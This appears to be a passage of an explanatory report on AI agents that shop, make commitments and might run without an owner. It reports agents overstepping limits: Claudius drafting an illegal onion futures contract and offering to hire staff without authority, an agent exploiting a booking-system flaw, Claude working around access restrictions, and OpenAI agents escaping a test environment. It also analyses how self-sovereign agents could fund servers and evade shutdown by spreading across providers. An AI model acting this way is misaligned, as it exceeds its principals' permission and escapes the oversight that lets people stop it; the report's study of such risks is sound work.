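Limiting which companies an agent can pay offers less protection on a large marketplace, where thousands of independent sellers may write the product pages but the payment goes to the marketplace itself. An agent could follow a dishonest seller's instructions and buy an overpriced kettle without paying an unapproved company. To prevent that, the mandate has to name the product, or the marketplace has to remove the seller's text before agents read it.

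None of these measures protects information. A misled agent might reveal its principal's address or order history without spending anything, and the payment firm would have no transaction to examine.

### Exceeding the principal's permission

Spending limits work best against an agent that buys too much. The ten kettles in the earlier example cost $600, so a payment firm enforcing an $80 limit would have declined the order. But the most interesting cases from Project Vend involved promises, which no payment firm would see.

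In one of them, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the difference. Neither agent accounted for the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and they dropped the plan only when another employee told them about it.

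An ordinary spending limit would not have stopped the onion contract, because no money was due until January. The shop would have owed $260 at $1.30 a pound and $780 at $2.60, with no maximum. The contract the agents had been about to commit the shop to was also illegal.

Another time, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius began negotiating to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. The right safeguard in both cases is a rule that only a named person can sign contracts or hire staff. The business should also tell people who deal with its agent about this rule, because someone who reasonably relied on the agent's promise might otherwise try to enforce it.

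Other agents have misused systems they were supposed to use normally. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in a simulated gym's booking system in 9 of 10 controlled tests by the security firm Aikido, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). The principal's spending limit doesn't prevent this kind of misuse. The business that runs the booking system has to enforce its rules on its own server because it can't rely on a customer's agent to follow them.

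Claude has also taken actions on real websites that it shouldn't have. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four categories, none of which covers purchases or account sign-ups. In the two closest categories, Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.

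Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and they don't show that Claude makes unauthorized purchases. The case of data behind a fee still matters to sellers, because when an agent gets paid data without paying, there is no charge for a bank to decline. A website can prevent this only by checking access properly. Spending limits don't help with sensitive forms either, and the remedy is to require a person's approval before the agent submits anything.

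### What Meta has reported about Muse

On October 21, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave analysts the first large set of figures for an agent that shops for the general public. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million users in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent in the approximately six weeks it had been available. A quarter of them used it every day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200.

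The 10 million figure counts everyone who set up an agent, including any who did little else with it, though Osmonbekov's headline describes them all as having "used" Muse. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, also refers to people who have set up accounts. If a quarter of them use Muse daily, that is at least 2.5 million people, but "shopping" may include asking about products every day without ever buying one.

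Without the number of purchases, Muse's total sales can't be estimated closely. At $200 per purchase, Muse would have handled $2 billion if every account holder had bought something once, but only $40 million if one in 50 had. The average may also be misleading, since Muse can book travel, and a few $1,500 flights would raise it well above what most people spend.

The best sign that people buy things with Muse is that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits during the first week. Zuckerberg said that volumes exceeded both companies' expectations, but he didn't say what the limits were before or after. Both companies want more sales and can evidently raise a limit quickly, so principals who want a firm cap should set their own.

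Meta has a financial interest in impressive figures. It plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user as shopping grows. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, was more cautious and said adoption would probably be uneven among businesses that don't want to give up their relationships with customers. Li also expects that agents will eventually stop navigating websites as a person would. That change depends heavily on sellers, as Amazon's refusal to admit Muse shows.

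### Completed purchases and referred visits

Card networks are well placed to count agents' purchases, at least those that use special tokens. In December 2025, Visa said it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. Mastercard has announced first live agent payments in one country after another. These payments show that the technology works with real shops and real money. But hundreds of purchases is the scale of a pilot, and Visa's figure is a year old and long predates Muse.

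Even an up-to-date count from the networks would be too low, because it would miss agents that type in an ordinary card number. Adding the stablecoin figures wouldn't help, because artificial traffic inflates them and an average x402 payment of $0.14 has little in common with a $200 purchase through Muse.

The largest growth figures are for visits to shops. Adobe, which measures traffic to US retail websites, reported that visits from AI assistants rose by 693% during the 2025 holiday season compared with a year earlier, though from a small base. It counts people who click through to a shop from a link in an assistant's answer. The person then decides whether to buy and usually completes the checkout, so these visits are more like referrals from a search engine than orders placed by an agent. Since OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, much of the shopping that begins in ChatGPT works this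 way.

Using a broader measure, Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced $262 billion of worldwide online sales during the same season, about a fifth of the total. That includes sales in which a shop's own software recommended a product or answered a customer's question, so a person who bought a kettle after seeing "you may also like" could be counted without having used an agent. Salesforce also sells such software to retailers. The figure is useful to a shop deciding whether to improve its recommendations, but it doesn't measure how much agents buy.

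A good measure of how well agents buy would include the number of completed orders, the share that customers returned or disputed, and how often the agent misunderstood the request. Shops that take orders through ACP or UCP can already tell which orders an agent placed. Stripe should be able to see at least the payments and refunds for Muse, but it declined to comment to Osmonbekov.

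## Could an agent with no owner rent and keep its own servers?

Muse and the agents in those tests spend somebody else's money, and that person or company can stop them by cutting it off. An agent that earned its own income and paid for its own computing could keep running after the person who started it lost interest or died. If it then caused harm, there would be no owner to contact. An agent can already rent a small server if it has the money and finds a willing seller. Keeping the server is harder because the bills recur, and in the best-documented cases so far, a person has paid most of them.

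### What "self-sovereign" means

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) call an agent self-sovereign if, once launched, it holds its own private keys and makes decisions without human intervention. An agent with a wallet can pay without anyone's approval, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that whoever operates its servers can still shut them down.

A stricter definition comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper by researchers in Singapore and California. Their self-sovereign agent keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, with no continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

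- **Operational independence.** It carries out tasks without real-time supervision.
- **Resource autonomy.** It obtains enough money or computing to continue without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** No single person or company can easily shut it down, because it can continue elsewhere.
- **Adaptive capability.** It changes its methods when prices, rules or websites change.

The paper arranges these properties into four levels. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials. Ordinary shopping agents are at this level. At Level 2, the agent's income covers its costs, but it still depends on a particular host or on an account opened with somebody's identity. Closing that account stops the agent, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent survives the loss of any one host because it can resume elsewhere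 faster than others can shut it down. A Level 4 agent also adapts to whatever people do to stop it.

An agent at Level 2 can therefore rent a server, but it can't count on keeping one.

The agent would not need wishes of its own to do this. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets its goal, such as earning money or staying in operation, and that the agent never changes that goal. An ownerless agent would still have a developer. A court might hold the developer responsible, but the developer could no longer switch the agent off.

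An agent can also escape its owner's control without being self-sovereign. The AI policy essay *On the Loose*, from Hyperdimensional, discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and didn't try to get their own, so OpenAI could still turn them off. Conversely, an ownerless agent that translated documents for a fee and obeyed the law would be self-sovereign but not rogue.

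### What the agent would have to earn

Qu and colleagues express the economic condition as an inequality. Over a given period, an agent can fund itself if:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent that writes blog posts around the clock for 30 days would cost about $823 to run. The paper cites a running cost of about $1 an hour for a cheap model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which comes to $720. A small server costs $5 to $10 a month, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), and this estimate uses $10. The estimate also assumes $20 for search and other tools, $1 for blockchain fees, and $72, a tenth of the model bill, for work that the agent has to repeat.

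Qu and colleagues cite a developer named Benavides, who reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At that rate, the agent in the example would earn $857 in 30 days and have $34 left. The table shows what happens if it earns less, assuming it starts with $100 and its costs stay the same.

| Income over 30 days | Surplus or loss | How long the $100 lasts |
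|---|---|---|
| $857 ($200 every week) | $34 surplus | Indefinitely |
| $814 (5% less) | $9 loss | About 11 months |
| $429 (half) | $394 loss | About 8 days |
| Nothing | $823 loss | Less than 4 days |

The server is only about 1% of the cost, and the model is almost all the rest. A 4% drop in income would use up the whole surplus. Running for only eight hours a day would save money, but if income also fell to a third, the agent would lose about $9 a month because the server and tools would still cost the same.

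Unpaid work has a similar effect. In a hypothetical example from *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an agent charges $40 to build a web page and spends $30 on model use. If one client in four refuses to pay, the agent earns $120 from four jobs and spends $120 on them, leaving nothing for the server.

A single mistake could cost far more. In May 2026, an agent with access to its operator's AWS account rented five large servers to scan a hobbyist network, a job that Cross says the small server could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. AWS reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations. With a surplus of $34 a month, an agent would need more than four and a half years to pay even the reduced bill. An agent that paid in advance couldn't build up such a debt, but it would shut down when its money ran out.

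Better models won't necessarily let an ownerless agent earn enough to pay for its servers. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Newer models are far more capable, but anyone with a bank account can use them too. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition will push down the price of simple online jobs until agents earn barely enough to keep running. An ownerless agent may also have higher costs than its rivals, because few companies are willing to sell to it.

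The example also assumes that the agent pays a company for access to a model, and that company can cut it off. To avoid that risk, the agent would have to run a model itself on rented AI chips. Eight H200 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,300 for 30 days, or twenty times the income in the example.

An agent that steals computing or money doesn't have to meet this condition in the same way. Qu and colleagues raise the concern that crime will pay better than honest work, as does Hyperdimensional. An agent whose only goal is income might drift into fraud even if its developer never intended it to.

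An agent doesn't have to earn anything if somebody gives it enough money. A gift of $100,000 would keep the agent in the example running for ten years. Hyperdimensional describes meetings with people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe that software can't be dangerous. The break-even calculation is therefore a better guide to how many such agents could survive than to whether one could exist.

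### Agents that reportedly pay their own way

The entrepreneur Sigil Wen is trying to build such agents through a project called Conway. Its open-source template, the Automaton, monitors its wallet balance, spends less when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero, according to Bankless' *Web 4 Cost of Autonomy*. Conway sells servers and model use for stablecoins without requiring an account or an identity check, so there may be no named account holder. But Wen has bought physical servers for the service, so a person can still switch them off.

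According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, thousands of these agents were already running in February 2026, and agents used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. That spending doesn't show that the agents earned the money.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a first-person post by Tiphis, describes Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway's servers, as running for more than 230 hours and paying for its own computing in USDC. At $10 a month, the server would cost only about $3 for that time, plus the cost of model use. The payments also don't show that the agent earned the money, since anyone can send money to a wallet.

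*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife written in an agent's voice, gives a fuller account. The agent earned its $50 from one job in its second week, building a bot for a client. It also tried writing for two technical publishing sites, which banned or suspended its accounts without explanation. It bid for work on a marketplace for agents, which rejected every bid.

A person set and paid for this agent's daily budget. "The budget isn't mine," samiopenlife wrote in an earlier post, *What $15 a Day Buys You*. That post gave a budget of $15 a day and a total of $870 after 58 days, whereas $2,370 equals 79 days at $30. If the budget doubled after day 58, the agent had spent about $1,500 by day 79. With either total, its earnings covered no more than about 3% of its costs.

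In other projects, the person behind the agent is easier to see. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* introduces Tally, an agent given $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A human opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. After two days, Tally had earned nothing and recorded no spending. It was running several sessions a day, so somebody was presumably paying for the model separately.

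Rogue Agents, a small business run by several agents and one human, still had no revenue and nothing for sale on October 30, 2026. Rogue Agents' *What does it actually cost to run AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's free hosting credits ran out on October 20. The agents couldn't update the website until the next day, when the founder upgraded to a paid plan listed at $9 a month.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, has made far more money. People sent it joke tokens whose price then rose sharply, and its holdings were at one point worth more than $1 million on paper. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, remained involved in running it. Qu and colleagues count it as only partly self-sovereign and note that most agents of this kind rely on one source of income, typically joke tokens.

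These cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Several come from people or agents with something to sell, and nobody has audited the figures. An agent that made money illegally would have good reason not to publicize it. Still, the cases provide little evidence that agents already support themselves through legal work.

#### Why a developer might let go

A developer whose agent makes money has an obvious reason to keep control of it. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is harder to shut down, so it may earn more in the long run. They also expect that before fully independent agents appear, some developers will share their agent's wallet or take a cut of its surplus.

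That expectation is sensible, but it weakens the case for worrying about profitable agents with no owner. A developer who shares the wallet can stop the agent by withdrawing the money. One who only takes a cut has less control, but investigators may be able to trace the payments. Agents with no owner seem more likely to come from experiments, abandoned projects and deliberate releases than from successful businesses.

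### Are identity checks the main obstacle?

The argument that identity checks are an obstacle starts from the need to pay for computing, since an agent with no owner can't pass a bank's identity check in its own name. *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes finding and paying for computing as a surprisingly mundane barrier to the spread of rogue agents, but also reports researchers' warnings that money and identity checks may only delay that spread.

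The cases above partly test this argument. A person had already dealt with the main accounts and bills for samiopenlife, Tally and Rogue Agents, but the agents still earned almost nothing, so identity checks weren't what kept their revenue so low. For these agents, finding paying customers was a bigger obstacle than renting a server.

But identity also matters for earning money. The agent behind samiopenlife lost its accounts on two publishing sites, though it never learned why, and Tally sells its $39 handbook through Stripe, which checks the businesses it serves. An agent with no principal might find it easier to buy a server than to open the accounts that most people and companies would use to pay it. Stablecoins avoid some of this difficulty, but only if customers are willing to use them.

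Identity checks also have three general weaknesses. An agent may use a person's identity, either because that person opened an account for it or because someone misused their details without their knowledge. Checks vary between providers, and an agent needs only one provider that will accept it. Small orders, such as a $20 server, are subject to few checks.

But a borrowed identity doesn't make an agent ownerless. The person who knowingly opened the account can usually close it and may have to pay the bill. If they forget about the agent, it can keep running for a while, but their card will eventually expire and the bank or provider may ask for new details. If someone's details were misused, they can report the fraud once they notice it. Even when an identity check doesn't keep an agent out, it often gives investigators someone to contact.

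Identity checks are a modest obstacle for one small agent but a much larger one for an agent trying to run a powerful model independently. A $10 server can run the software that directs an agent but not a large AI model, so the agent must either pay a company to use its model or rent expensive chips. The largest cloud providers are cautious about renting AI chips to new customers, and a seller charging $17,300 a month has good reason to find out who is paying.

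According to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were improving at several skills needed for this kind of independence, but only in controlled, simplified settings, and were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models the institute tested are now at least a year old.

### What can stop an agent after it has paid

Even if nobody identifies an agent when it signs up, several companies can interfere with it later without knowing who is behind it, or even that it is an agent.

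A cloud provider can shut down a server that breaks its rules, and a model company can cut off a customer. The agent may then lose its data and any prepaid money. In the worked example, losing a $100 deposit would cancel about three months of surplus. An agent with a thin margin can't afford to lose many accounts, even if it can always find another provider.

An agent that keeps all its savings in one place can't pay for its next day of computing if a stablecoin issuer, exchange or wallet company freezes them. Tokens that no company controls avoid this problem, but the agent still needs a seller who accepts them.

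People who receive spam or suffer an attack can send an abuse report with the server's internet address to the company that hosts it. This works only if the victims notice and the provider acts. If the provider ignores complaints, people may start sending them to the companies that connect it to the internet or rent it space.

Providers keep logs of payments, connections and commands, which can help investigators link one server to others or to the person who set up the first. Logs don't stop an agent by themselves, and small providers may keep few of them. They are most useful when the agent has made a mistake, such as paying for two supposedly unrelated servers from the same wallet.

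The main weakness of all four controls is that they depend on somebody noticing a problem. A quiet agent that pays its bills gives a provider no reason to investigate. Сизов quotes a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, who fears that people may not notice an agent spreading until it is too late. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, because agents can split their work among several providers and countries.

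Even a few ownerless agents could do a lot of harm, as a few successful computer viruses have. But each provider an agent uses is another company that can cut it off, and each move costs money. The controls can therefore make an agent's business unprofitable without catching every agent at once. They are much less effective against an agent with a rich donor or stolen computing, because losing a deposit hardly affects it.

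#### Giving ownerless agents an identity

Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents, arguing that it would push agents that could do lawful work into crime. The essay proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier. Businesses could then refuse agents with a criminal record, and the authorities could freeze those agents' assets. Other agents would be free to trade. The proposal would not allow anonymous access to large amounts of computing.

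Software can abandon a bad reputation more easily than a person can. A banned agent might start again under a new identifier unless someone controls who gets one, and whoever does would need to know where the agent came from. Hyperdimensional suggests that identifiers could cover a whole model or model family, so that serious crimes by some agents would lead to restrictions on all ownerless agents using that model or family. This would make a fresh start harder, but it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

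Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of legal personhood, under which an agent could be sued, fined and required to carry insurance. They warn that full personhood could let people blame the agent for harm they had caused themselves, so the proposal would also keep those who enable or profit from the agent liable. Victims would have a claim on the agent's money, but this would help them only if the agent had some left and a court could reach it.
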